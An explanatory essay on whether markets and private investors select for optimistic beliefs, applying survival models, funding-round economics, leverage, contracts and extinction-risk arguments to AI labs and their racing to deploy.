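How much people save can therefore decide who wins. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution, ψ, measures how willing someone is to postpone spending. When savings earn more, a person with a high ψ spends less today, while a person with a low ψ spends more today because they want steady spending over time. Under standard preferences, ψ must equal 1/γ, so anyone who strongly dislikes risk must also be reluctant to postpone spending. Epstein–Zin preferences let risk aversion and willingness to postpone spending vary independently.

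In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) studied two investors with the same recursive preferences but different beliefs. They live forever and trade continuously in a complete market. Growth in total output has volatility σ, and the risky asset is a claim on all output.

The method starts with an investor who has lost almost everything, so that the other investor sets prices alone. If the poor investor's wealth grows faster than the other's at those prices, the poor investor recovers. If each investor would recover from near-ruin, both survive. This method is close to the 1991 shortcut, but here it gives the right answer. Borovička (2013), an earlier draft, proves that the possibility of a comeback stops affecting an investor's decisions as their share of wealth approaches zero.

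Suppose the accurate investor owns nearly all the wealth and the optimist overstates annual growth by δ. Three things make the log growth rates of their wealth differ. The formulas below restate QuantEcon's in terms of δ.

The first is the risk premium. The accurate investor keeps 100% of their wealth in the risky asset, because someone has to own it all, and the premium is γσ². The optimist holds an extra δ/(γσ²) and so earns an extra

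δ/(γσ²) × γσ² = δ

The optimist's additional average return happens to equal the size of their mistake.

Volatility reduces growth by half the variance of returns, so the larger holding costs the optimist

½σ²[(1 + δ/(γσ²))² − 1] = δ/γ + δ²/(2γ²σ²)

For small mistakes the first term matters most, and if γ is above 1 it is smaller than the premium earned. The second term grows with the square of the mistake, so it outweighs the first when the mistake is large enough.

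The last channel is saving. The optimist expects a better return than the accurate investor does, and changes their spending accordingly. This adds

(ψ − 1) × [δ + δ²/(2γσ²)]

to the optimist's relative growth. The term in square brackets is the extra return the optimist expects, after an allowance for risk. If ψ is above 1 they save more because of it, and the saving makes them richer even if the return never arrives. If ψ is below 1, they spend money they are not going to earn.

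With standard preferences, ψ = 1/γ, the optimist's relative growth is −δ²/(2γσ²). This is the negative of the belief's relative entropy, divided by γ, so any mistaken belief makes it negative. An optimist with γ above 1 still gains from the premium but loses more by overspending.

### A worked case

Let γ = 3, σ = 3% and ψ = 1. The saving channel is then zero, because both investors spend the same fraction of their wealth whatever return they expect.

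Begin with an optimist who is nearly ruined. They recover if the extra premium exceeds the cost of volatility:

δ > δ/γ + δ²/(2γ²σ²)

Dividing by δ and rearranging gives

δ < 2γ(γ − 1)σ² = 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.0009 = 0.0108

An optimist who overstates growth by less than 1.08 percentage points a year therefore survives.

Now suppose the optimist owns nearly everything. They have bid up the price, so the true premium is only γσ² − δ. The accurate investor holds δ/(γσ²) less of the risky asset than the optimist does. This costs them some premium and spares them some volatility, and they recover if the second effect is larger:

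δ/γ − δ²/(2γ²σ²) > δ/(γσ²) × (γσ² − δ)

which simplifies to

δ > 2γ(γ − 1)σ²/(2γ − 1) = 0.0108/5 = 0.00216

Below about 0.22 points the accurate investor cannot recover, and the optimist dominates. Between 0.22 and 1.08 points both survive. Above 1.08 points the optimist vanishes.

| Optimist's overstatement of growth (points a year) | Optimist's risky holding when nearly ruined (share of own wealth) | Optimist's growth advantage when nearly ruined (points a year) | Accurate investor's growth advantage when nearly ruined (points a year) | Outcome |
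|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 137% | 0.06 | −0.04 | Optimist dominates |
| 0.5 | 285% | 0.18 | 0.44 | Both survive |
| 1.5 | 656% | −0.39 | 5.94 | Optimist vanishes |

In the middle row, the poorer investor has the advantage. While accurate investors set the price, the asset pays a premium of 0.27 points, and the optimist profits by borrowing to buy it. Once optimists set the price, the premium is −0.23 points, and the accurate investor profits by shorting the asset.

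The beliefs implied by people's bets also help explain the result. *Survival in speculative markets* (Dindo, 2019) analyses survival in terms of "effective" beliefs, which depend on how a trader spreads consumption across possible outcomes, and "effective" discount factors, which depend on how they spread it over time. In the worked case, the accurate investor holds the portfolio that a Kelly investor would choose if they thought the premium was 0.09 points instead of 0.27. Accurate but cautious people therefore bet as if they were pessimists, and a little optimism corrects for this.

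The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. With ψ = 0.5 instead of 1, an optimist vanishes if their optimism exceeds 0.11 points. With ψ above 4/3, no level of optimism is too high for survival, because an investor who expects enormous returns also saves enormously. Borovička notes that much asset-pricing research uses parameter values that allow this.

Volatility matters even more, because both thresholds rise with its square. At 20% a year, a rough assumption for shares, the optimist would dominate up to 9.6 points and survive up to 48. But that volatility also implies the 12% risk premium calculated earlier, so these figures mainly show how fragile the calculation is.

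All of this takes a very long time. A nearly ruined optimist with an advantage of 0.18 percentage points a year needs almost 400 years to double their wealth relative to the accurate investor's. In one of Borovička's simulations, the distribution of consumption between the two investors took 2,500 years to settle. Borovička argues that models with a single risk are a poor guide to timing, and the earlier comparison of one stock with 500 supports this.

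### Pessimists and people who learn

Optimists are more likely to survive than pessimists who make equally large mistakes, because pessimists hold less of the risky asset and so earn less of the premium. In the worked case, any pessimist vanishes, however small the error. Capital would therefore shift towards optimists even if investors' mistakes were initially balanced.

There are exceptions. QuantEcon considers pessimists in an economy with 2% volatility and ψ of about 1.5. Those who understate growth by 0.2, 0.5 or 1 percentage point a year cannot recover from near-ruin at any level of risk aversion (γ) tested. A pessimist who understates it by 2 points can recover if γ is between about 2.7 and 6.2. This investor shorts the risky asset heavily and saves because they expect to make a fortune.

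The other, more important exception arises when γ is below 1. Accurate investors then take more risk than the Kelly rule recommends, so slight pessimism makes their wealth grow faster. With γ = 0.5 and ψ = 1, an investor who understates growth by a hundredth of a percentage point a year eventually owns all the wealth. Investors benefit from whichever mistake offsets their attitude to risk. If the people funding AI labs are nearly indifferent to risk, as some may be when a lab is a small part of a large fortune, extra optimism would hurt them. Luck also matters more when risk aversion is very low. As γ approaches zero, either investor may take over, because whoever falls behind keeps making huge bets and usually loses what remains.

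Kogan and colleagues' 2004 model and Borovička's model both assume that the mistaken investor never learns. This is hard to accept for AI, where new revenue figures come out every quarter. Borovička expected learning to have odd effects under Epstein–Zin preferences but left the question open. The worked case suggests one such effect. An optimist who cuts an overstatement from 1.5 points to 0.1 eventually wins instead of certainly losing, but one who learns the exact truth no longer has an advantage over other accurate investors, so a small error is better for the optimist than none.

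### From portfolios to labs

The optimist's advantage comes from a premium for bearing risks that investors cannot avoid by diversifying. De Long and colleagues stress that their result holds only if noise traders' errors affect the whole market, since accurate investors could otherwise spread their money over many assets and trade against the errors until the mispricing disappeared. Being too optimistic about one lab's next model therefore earns an investor nothing extra for bearing that lab's particular risks, but being too optimistic about AI in general might earn a premium, because a slump in AI would hurt many other companies too.

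If the other buyers of AI shares are already optimists, the premium may be small or negative, and even that investor may simply be overpaying. Nobody can observe the premium directly, so it is hard to tell which situation AI investors are in.

The argument is much weaker for developers. In these models, total output doesn't depend on who owns the assets, and beliefs affect only how people divide it. A lab's beliefs also affect total output, because an overoptimistic lab may build data centres that nobody needs and a cautious one may not build a product that customers would have bought.

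The investors in the models also adjust their holdings continuously. The optimist who keeps 285% of their wealth in the risky asset sells a little after every fall in its price, and so never goes bankrupt. A lab with multi-year compute commitments cannot shrink its bet like this. If revenue disappoints, it owes the same payments out of a smaller business, so its effective stake rises just when it should fall under the Kelly rule. An overstatement that a fund could survive for centuries might therefore bankrupt a lab in one bad year, unless its investors put in more money.

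## How private capital chooses founders

A lab that loses money survives only while investors keep financing it, so a few people's beliefs can decide at each funding round whether it continues. This market is very different from those in market-selection models. Investors can back a founder or stay out, but they can rarely bet against one. They learn mainly from funded projects. They may also own small stakes in many companies, while a founder's wealth depends on one.

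### The keenest buyers set the price

Suppose a lab wants to raise $30 billion and presents its plans to five investors, each of whom can put in $15 billion. They value the lab, including the new money, at $50 billion, $80 billion, $100 billion, $150 billion and $300 billion. The lab needs only two of them, so it can set its valuation at $150 billion and sell a 20% stake. The valuation would be the same if the other three investors thought the lab worthless.

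Short selling means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If each investor could either buy or short $15 billion of shares, the valuation would fall to $80 billion. At that price, the three most optimistic investors would buy $30 billion of shares from the lab and $15 billion from the investor who values the lab at $50 billion and shorts it. The lab would still raise $30 billion, but would have to give up 37.5% of its shares.

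Edward Miller made this argument about ordinary shares in 1977. When short selling is difficult, the price reflects the opinions of the most optimistic buyers who can together afford to hold all the shares. Disagreement alone can therefore raise the price. If all five investors had agreed on their average estimate, the valuation would have been $136 billion.

A year later, Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that the price can exceed even the most optimistic buyer's estimate if buyers expect to resell. Suppose half of all investors think a lab's future lies in sales to businesses, and the other half think it lies in sales to consumers. Next year's news will favour one market or the other, with equal probability. Investors whose market it favours will then value the lab at $120 billion, and the rest at $80 billion. Nobody today thinks the shares are worth more than $100 billion to someone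 who keeps them. But some investors will pay $120 billion next year whatever the news is, so investors bid nearly that much now. Backers of a private lab can hope to resell in a later funding round or after a stock market listing.

Overpricing gives a lab cheap capital even if its backers eventually lose money. By then the lab will have spent their money on chips and salaries, and staying out will not have given the sceptics any more money to invest in the next round.

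### The winner's curse

Investors can overpay even if none of them is biased. When several people estimate the value of the same thing, the highest estimate is usually too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971, after noticing that companies that won auctions for drilling rights often earned poor returns.

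Suppose a lab is really worth $100 billion, and investors' estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $40 billion. If the lab needs two backers, the second-highest estimate sets the price.

| Investors approached | Average highest estimate | Average second-highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $147 billion | $120 billion |
| 20 | $175 billion | $156 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | $186 billion |

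A founder who approaches a hundred investors instead of five can therefore expect a valuation more than 50% higher for the same lab. Investors who understand the winner's curse offer less than their own estimate of the lab's value, and even less when they have many rivals, so investors who don't understand it win more of the deals.

The same arithmetic applies when an investor chooses among founders. If twenty founders with equally good companies make honest forecasts with this much scatter, the highest will average about $175 billion. An investor who funds the highest forecast will usually pick a founder who is too optimistic about this venture, even though that founder may have no general tendency to optimism and their next forecast could well be right on average.

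### Learning only from projects that went ahead

Experience may not correct these mistakes, because investors learn from a biased sample of projects. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, models investors who judge a project by the records of earlier ones that gave them the same impression. They invest if those projects earned more, on average, than the new one costs. This rule would work if the records covered every project that anyone had considered, but they cover only the ones that somebody carried out.

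In Jehiel's example, half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. Investors notice different things about the same business. A lucrative one looks Good to half of the investors who examine it and Medium to the rest, while a poor one looks Bad to half and Medium to the rest. A business that looks Medium therefore has an even chance of being lucrative.

Suppose a lucrative business earns $200 million, a poor one earns nothing, and either costs $150 million to start. Businesses that look Medium earn $100 million on average, less than they cost to start, so investors who know the odds back only those that look Good to them. A newcomer who studies the businesses these investors backed finds that all of them were lucrative. Half of them look Medium to the newcomer, who concludes that businesses that look Medium always succeed.

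If all investors reason like the newcomer, some poor businesses get started and appear in the records, which reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. With these numbers, investors end up backing half of the businesses that look Medium to them. Judging by the records, investors would then conclude that Medium businesses earn $150 million on average, just enough to cover their cost, when the true average is $100 million.

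Well-informed investors make the others' mistake worse because they avoid businesses that are likely to fail, which leaves fewer failures in the records. If half of all investors know the odds, the other half will back every Medium business they see. Jehiel also sketches a version with successive generations, in which optimism can rise and fall in cycles. People who study a generation of well-chosen start-ups are too ready to start companies themselves, and their failures make the next generation more cautious.

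The bias disappears if everyone forms the same impression of a given project, and it can reverse if better impressions don't reliably go with better returns. Neither exception seems likely to reduce the bias much in frontier AI, where investors disagree widely and presumably can tell good plans from bad to some extent. Investors also have only a handful of well-known labs to study. A new lab that closely resembles these successes may resemble many unfunded, forgotten proposals just as closely.

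### Bets that nobody can place

Private markets lack other bets besides short selling. Blume and Easley give an example of how damaging such a gap can be. An asset returns $2 for every dollar invested. One investor knows this, and another is certain that the return will be $3. Both have a risk aversion of γ = 0.5, so they save more when they expect higher returns. With the example's discount factor, the accurate investor saves a quarter of their wealth each round and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both earn the true return on what they save, so the optimist's wealth grows by half relative to the accurate investor's every round. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate investor has only 2.5% of their combined wealth after nine rounds.

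In a complete market, an investor who was certain of a false outcome would lose everything at once, but this optimist loses nothing by being wrong because nobody can offer a bet on whether the return will be 2 or 3. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, and an optimist who sees a return of 2 every time ought to notice the error. But the optimist also survives in a more complicated version with less extreme beliefs, and would vanish from that version if the missing bet were added.

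Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show more generally that when there are fewer securities than possible outcomes, investors with different beliefs may make the same trades, so the market cannot reward one over the other. Suppose a share in a lab will be worth nothing, $100 or $200. One investor puts the chances at 25%, 50% and 25%. Another expects an extreme result and puts them at 40%, 20% and 40%. If neither minds risk, both value the share at $100 and have no reason to trade. A security that paid $1 only if the share reached $200 would give them a reason, because one would value it at 25 cents and the other at 40 cents.

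Coury and Sciubba prove that some beliefs that never approach the truth are always consistent with survival in incomplete markets. They also construct cases in which a trader with mistaken beliefs survives and permanently influences prices despite being less patient than an accurate trader, though the same trader would not survive in a complete market.

Limits on borrowing protect mistaken investors in another way. In *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity*, Cao (2014) assumes that people can borrow only against assets the lender can seize, not against their future wages. Optimists whose bets fail lose their collateral but keep their wages and can start trading again immediately, so mistaken beliefs cannot drive anyone out of the market. Founders have similar protection. If their company fails, they lose their shares but can still earn a salary or raise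 money for another company.

Whether these optimists stay rich depends on which trades the market allows. In one of Cao's simulations, investors can buy a single asset but cannot short it or borrow against it. The optimists postpone consumption to buy more of it, which raises its price and makes them richer. When they can borrow against the asset, they end up with little financial wealth. In the published version, Cao (2018) concludes that stricter margin requirements, which force buyers to put up more of their own money, protect optimists' wealth and make prices more volatile.

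In later simulations, Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, also finds that mistaken traders survive when they must provide collateral. However, prices in these simulations are most volatile at intermediate margin requirements, which complicates the earlier conclusion about prices.

A funding round where investors pay cash and nobody can sell short resembles the simulation in which Cao's optimists do best. Debt may therefore be one of the few ways private markets can take money from optimists.

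### Borrowing to back a belief

Debt gives optimists more influence before it ruins them. In *Managing The Leverage Cycle*, Geanakoplos (2010) argues that borrowing lets a small group of enthusiasts buy a huge quantity of assets and push up the price, provided that sceptics cannot sell short. An investor who buys a $100 asset with $20 of their own money and $80 of debt gains or loses 5% of their capital when the price moves by 1%.

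If the investor who values the lab at $300 billion in the earlier funding round can borrow $15 billion, they can buy all $30 billion of shares without a partner, so the lab can raise its valuation from $150 billion to $300 billion. The investor who values it at $150 billion might provide the loan, because they would consider the shares worth $15 billion, just enough to repay it. If the lab proves to be worth $150 billion, the borrower loses everything. Had they bought shares at the $300 billion valuation without borrowing, they would have kept half of their money.

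Borrowers also look most skilful just before they fail. Suppose that AI shares rise by 50% a year for two years and then halve. Ignoring interest, an investor who always borrows as much as they own to buy more shares has four times their original wealth after the boom, while an equally optimistic investor without debt has 2.25 times theirs. After the crash, the borrower has nothing, and the other investor still has 12.5% more than they started with. Anyone choosing between them at the end of the second year would probably have chosen the borrower.

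Lenders can make the collapse worse. In the crashes Geanakoplos describes, bad news increases uncertainty, nervous lenders demand more collateral, and buyers who relied on debt have to sell or go bankrupt. In 2006, investors held $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities that later turned toxic, but had put in only about $150 billion of their own money, so a price fall of about 6% was enough to wipe it out. After the crash, buyers could typically borrow less than 20 cents for every dollar of their own. A lab that needs new loans to meet its compute commitments could similarly lose access to credit just when its revenue disappoints.

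Lenders restrain optimism about avoiding failure more than optimism about the size of a success, because they care about failure but have little interest in how large a success might be. Suppose a lender thinks a lab has a 30% chance of failing and repaying nothing. Ignoring interest, the lender will advance $70 million for a promise of $100 million. A founder who puts the chance of failure at 10% expects to repay $90 million on average, and will find the loan expensive. A founder who agrees with the lender about the chance of failure but expects twice as much profit from success will think the loan fairly priced, and may want to borrow much more.

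### Backers who want the risk

Investors with accurate beliefs can still prefer reckless founders. For example, a fund might put $1 billion into each of twenty companies. Each company can follow a careful plan, which is certain to make the fund's stake worth $1.5 billion, or a bold plan, which has a 5% chance of making the stake worth $40 billion and a 95% chance of making it worthless. The bold plan is worth $2 billion on average. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the fund has a 64% chance of at least one success, and a single success would double its money.

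A founder has only one company. Suppose a founder's shares will be worth $150 million under the careful plan, or $4 billion if the bold plan works, and the founder has $10 million of other wealth. With logarithmic utility, they would accept the bold plan only if they thought its chance of success was at least 46%. A founder who knew the chance was 5% would refuse, and the fund would look for somebody else.

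An extreme overoptimist might accept, but so might somebody with accurate beliefs who doesn't mind risk. Being rich can have the same effect. A founder with logarithmic utility and $6 billion of other wealth would take the bold plan even at a 5% chance. Capital here selects for bold behaviour, so it favours overoptimism only to the extent that bold founders tend to be overoptimistic. If most of them are, the fund will mostly back overoptimists without intending to or noticing.

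Limited liability can make the preference for risk harmful. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so some of the losses from a failed plan fall on the company's creditors. Suppose a lab owes its suppliers $20 billion. A careful plan would make the business worth $35 billion, leaving $15 billion for the shareholders. A bold plan has a 30% chance of making it worth $80 billion and a 70% chance of making it worth $5 billion, an average of $27.5 billion. The shareholders would get either $60 billion or nothing, an average of $18 billion, so they prefer the bold plan even though it reduces the average value of the business by $7.5 billion. The suppliers' average payment falls from $20 billion to $9.5 billion.

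Suppliers that anticipate this can charge more or demand payment upfront. Suppliers that also own shares in the lab have less to gain from the bold plan, because they would bear part of the loss as creditors. Amazon and Nvidia are in roughly this position with OpenAI.

Backers' tolerance for risk also depends on how independent their investments are. If all twenty companies succeeded or failed together, for example because they all depended on demand for AI, the fund would have a 95% chance of losing everything. AI labs do tend to succeed and fail together, so the argument is weaker for a fund that holds only AI companies than for a pension fund or large technology company that has put a small part of its wealth into AI.

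### Contracts that restrain optimists

Investors who recognise a founder's optimism can allow for it in the contract. *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006) presents a model in which optimistic founders choose short-term debt and realistic founders choose long-term debt, so investors can tell them apart.

Suppose a project needs $100 million and has a 60% chance of being worth $200 million. If it goes badly, the founder must change the plan to save $80 million of value. With short-term debt, the lender takes control and keeps the $80 million if the project goes badly, and is owed $113 million if it goes well. With long-term debt, the founder keeps $20 million in the bad case and must repay $127 million in the good one. The lender breaks even on average under either contract.

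A founder who knows the odds expects to make $52 million under either contract and prefers the long-term loan, because it spreads the money more evenly between good and bad outcomes. An optimist who believes the project has a 90% chance of going well expects $78 million from the short-term loan and $68 million from the long-term one. The optimist prefers the short-term loan because the repayment is lower and losing control seems unlikely.

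The handover of control matters because optimists are slow to admit that a plan has failed. Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism* explains that they are unlikely to adapt the business without pressure from an outside investor, and that those with short-term debt tend to perform better. Lenders can set similar conditions in other loans through covenants, which often transfer control to the lender when earnings fall below a set level, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (2020) describes. A higher threshold makes the transfer more likely and can let the lender close a project the founder wants to continue.

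These contracts fund optimists but limit how long they can act on a mistake. Such contracts may work less well for frontier labs. An earnings covenant is of little use when the lab plans to lose money for years, so investors would need other warning signs, such as missed revenue targets. The contracts also work only if the investor who takes over is less optimistic than the founder. Taking control achieves little if the lab has already signed computing contracts it cannot cancel.

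Some investors may not want to correct a founder's optimism. Landier and Thesmar argue that optimism makes running a company more rewarding, which could help explain why entrepreneurs put so much of their wealth into a single business for an apparently modest return. An investor can benefit by paying an optimistic founder in shares. If the investor values a block of shares at $5 million and the founder values it at $20 million, this is much cheaper than paying a salary. Because an optimist will work for less, an investor with accurate beliefs might choose one over an equally able realist.

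### Why overconfident entrepreneurs persist

Overconfidence in the strict sense, being too sure of one's own information, may last for a different reason. In a 2001 paper on the evolution of overconfidence, Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch considered people who choose one after another and can see earlier choices. Rational people give weight to those choices and eventually follow the crowd whatever their own information suggests, so their choices reveal nothing new. Overconfident people, whom Bernardo and Welch call entrepreneurs, keep acting on their own information, which reveals it to others.

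For example, suppose founders choose in turn between two technical approaches, and each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time. When earlier founders' choices and their own evidence balance out, founders follow their own evidence. If the first two founders choose the same approach, a rational third founder will choose it too, even if their own evidence favours the other, and so will everyone after them. The founders have a 31% chance of settling permanently on the wrong approach. If 101 overconfident founders each followed their own evidence instead, the majority would choose the right approach about 98% of the time.

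The overconfident founders who supply this information are each right only 60% of the time, while a late imitator of the rational crowd is right 69% of the time. In Bernardo and Welch's model, the overconfident founders therefore fail more often than imitators, but groups that contain some of them make better decisions. Overconfidence can persist because the advantage to the group offsets the losses to individuals.

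An investor who owns shares in both the pioneers and the imitators receives some of the group's benefit, and so could reasonably fund overconfident founders while expecting most of them to lose money. But the benefit is small when there are few founders. With five, the majority would be right 68% of the time, no better than the rational crowd. The benefit also depends on others being able to see what the pioneers did and how it turned out, and AI labs keep many of their methods and failed experiments secret.

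## Why markets cannot reward accurate beliefs about extinction

Investors who expect too much of AI progress or revenue tend to lose money eventually, even if it takes decades. Optimism about safety may never lose them money in this way, because if AI kills everyone, nobody can collect on having predicted it.

### A bet that pays nobody

Suppose the true chance that AI destroys the world, and every market with it, is 10% a year. One investor believes this, and another believes the chance is zero. Both have logarithmic utility and save the same share of their wealth. They can trade claims on every outcome, including the end of the world. As in the earlier example of the AI product, each divides their savings in proportion to the probability they assign to each outcome. The accurate investor puts 90 cents of every dollar saved on survival and 10 cents on catastrophe, while the optimist puts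 the whole dollar on survival.

Suppose the world has a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, and two investors each put $100 into a betting pool that is shared among the winning bets in proportion to their size. The accurate investor bets $90 on survival and $10 on catastrophe, while the optimist bets all $100 on survival. If the world survives the year, the optimist has $105.26 and the accurate investor has $94.74, so the optimist is about 1.11 times as rich. If both keep betting the same shares of their wealth, the optimist is 2.9 times as rich after ten surviving years, although the world had only a 35% chance of lasting that long.

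In an ordinary market, an investor who was certain of survival would lose everything in the first bad year. If that bad year brings extinction, it also ends the market. The complete-market theorem still holds formally, because the world has a 99.5% chance of ending within 50 years and the accurate investor then owns every claim that pays. But those claims are worthless, because there is nothing left to buy with them.

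| Believed yearly chance of catastrophe | Wealth after ten surviving years, per $100 held by the investor who believes zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 1% | $90 |
| 10% | $35 |
| 20% | $11 |

These figures would be the same whether the true annual chance of extinction were zero or 50%. Whenever humanity survives, the investors who thought extinction least likely end up richest.

In practice, hardly anyone would buy a claim that pays after extinction, because its owner could not spend the money. If nobody trades such claims and both investors still save the same share of their wealth, they earn the same returns and the ratio of their wealth stays constant. In that case, the market does not select between their beliefs.

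The two investors could avoid this problem by settling the bet in advance. The optimist might pay $100 today in return for $200 in ten years if the world still exists. Ignoring ordinary interest, the accurate investor expects to repay only $70 on average, while the optimist, who is sure the world will survive, expects a profit of $100. The accurate investor has made a good bargain and can enjoy the money for up to ten years. But investors' returns can be compared at the end of the bet only if the world survives, and in that case the accurate investor has lost $100.

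### Why save for a world that may not exist?

People who think extinction is more likely also have less reason to save. With logarithmic utility, the share of wealth a person saves each year equals their discount factor multiplied by the probability they assign to surviving the year. If both investors have a discount factor of 0.96, the optimist saves 96% of their wealth and the accurate investor saves 86.4%. The optimist's relative wealth then grows by a factor of 0.96/0.864, or about 1.11, each year, the same rate as before, even if nobody bets on extinction.

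In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compared the risk of extinction with the ordinary risk of dying. People can partly offset their own mortality by having children who outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too. In every scenario they considered, extinction risk made people more impatient. The paradox is that people who take the danger more seriously therefore invest less, including in preventing it.

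If many investors thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher returns to attract savings. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) examined how such fears should show up in financial markets. In an earlier version of the argument, they noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, which suggested either that advanced AI was far off or that markets were badly underestimating it.

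Low rates may not be good evidence of either. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI labour to go to people in proportion to their wealth, and so have a reason to save more before it arrives. In a later Maresca model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

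Fear of extinction probably has little effect on how much most people save. Someone who puts the risk at 1% a year would take about 70 years to fall to half the wealth of an equally patient optimist. Even someone who puts it at 10% a year has, by their own estimate, a one in three chance of needing money in ten years, and may doubt that estimate enough to keep paying into a pension.

### Disasters that leave a market behind

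Caution can pay very well when a disaster destroys wealth but leaves people able to trade. Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, studies disasters of this kind, such as the Great Depression, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. One investor in the model learns by Bayes' rule, and a more cautious one plans for a worse case. When they can trade disaster insurance and their expectations stay constant, the cautious investor's relative wealth after t years and N disasters is its starting value multiplied by

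e^(−(c − b)t) × (c/b)^N

where c and b are the numbers of disasters a year that the cautious investor and the other investor expect.

For example, suppose disasters happen once every ten years on average. The cautious investor knows this (c = 0.1), but the other investor expects one every fifty years (b = 0.02). In each quiet year, the cautious investor's wealth falls by about 8% relative to the other's. If they start with equal wealth, the cautious investor has less than half as much as the other after ten quiet years. A disaster then multiplies the cautious investor's relative wealth by five, leaving them more than twice as rich as the other.

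Li also shows that, if investors have logarithmic utility and all save the same share of their wealth, accurate investors win in the long run even when nobody sells disaster insurance. Those who fear a crash can hold fewer shares, so missing insurance alone does not protect careless investors in this model. In the extinction example, careless investors avoid losing to accurate ones because no market exists afterwards.

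Beliefs about AI safety cover both extinction and survivable disasters. An investor who correctly expects a serious but survivable accident could profit by avoiding the shares that would fall. But if a long quiet period came first, the investor would look foolish, and clients might withdraw their money before the accident happened.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Even a catastrophe short of extinction can harm a lab less than it harms everyone else. Strangers have no contract with the lab, so they cannot protect themselves by charging more or demanding payment upfront, as the suppliers in the earlier example of limited liability could.

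Suppose a lab worth $500 billion can release a model that would add $20 billion to its value but might cause $10 trillion of damage. Leaving aside any benefit to customers, society gains from the release only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.2%. But shareholders can lose no more than the company, even if courts seize all of it, so they gain from the release whenever the chance is below about 3.8%. A lab that correctly puts the chance at 1% and a lab that puts it at 0.01% would both benefit their shareholders by releasing the model. Investors who care only about the value of their shares therefore have no reason to prefer the lab with the better estimate.

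Investors who own a slice of the whole economy have more reason to object to the release. If the chance of disaster were 1%, a fund that owned 1% of the lab and bore 1% of the damage would gain about $0.2 billion from the release and lose $1 billion on average. But a fund that paid to reduce the risk would still bear the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a similar argument from Matheny, who wrote in 2007 that extinction risks are market failures because no individual gains perceptibly from paying to reduce them.

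Documents written for investors show the same division. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

### The most optimistic lab decides

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each acts if they estimate its value to be positive. The person with the most favourable estimate then decides for the whole group.

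Suppose that releasing a certain AI tool would do $100 billion more harm than good. Each lab able to release it makes an honest estimate of the net benefit, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100 billion. A single lab has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial. With five labs making independent estimates, the chance that at least one releases the tool is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. If three of the five labs had to agree before a release, the chance would be only 3%.

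The winner's curse applies here too, but the result is a harmful release instead of an overpriced investment. Bostrom and colleagues argued that people in this position should follow a principle of conformity, giving weight to what the others would do as well as to their own judgement.

Funding affects the problem by changing the number of labs. An investor who spreads financial risk by backing ten labs instead of one may increase the risk of a harmful release, unless the labs share so much information that they make the same mistakes or correct each other's.

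### When the catastrophe cancels out

A lab may not delay deployment even if a catastrophe would kill its own staff and shareholders. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, Tan (2026) sets out conditions under which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when players deploy.

Two identical players, who do not mind risk, race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human mental work. If one waits, the other deploys. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the first player wins a prize V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The average payoffs are

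deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting: −(1 − π)D

Deploying first is better by πV − I. The catastrophe costs a player the same either way, so it drops out.

If I is $100 billion, V is $500 billion, π is 90% and D is $10 trillion, deploying first is worth −$650 billion on average and waiting is worth −$1,000 billion. Each player deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. Doubling D lowers both payoffs, to −$1,650 billion and −$2,000 billion, but deploying is still better by $350 billion.

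With these numbers, the players race once the prize exceeds $111 billion. Deployment would be worth its expected cost to the first player only if the prize exceeded $1,222 billion, and to the two players together only if it exceeded $2,333 billion. Tan calls the range between $111 billion and $1,222 billion the "suicide region". This range widens as the catastrophe becomes worse.

Players who fear an enormous catastrophe therefore behave the same way in this race as players who expect a modest one, so it matters little which of them gets funded. Beliefs about the chance of safety, π, still matter slightly, because only safe AI wins the prize. Raising π from 90% to 99% lowers the prize needed to start the race from $111 billion to $101 billion.

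If a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the prospect of catastrophe affects its decision again, but as a reason to race faster. A player that puts its own chance of safety at 92% and its rival's at 90% sees an extra benefit of $200 billion from deploying first, or $400 billion if D doubles. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Two players can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in roughly this way. Tan connects the premium with the unilateralist's curse, but the curse requires only independent decisions, so it can arise without a race.

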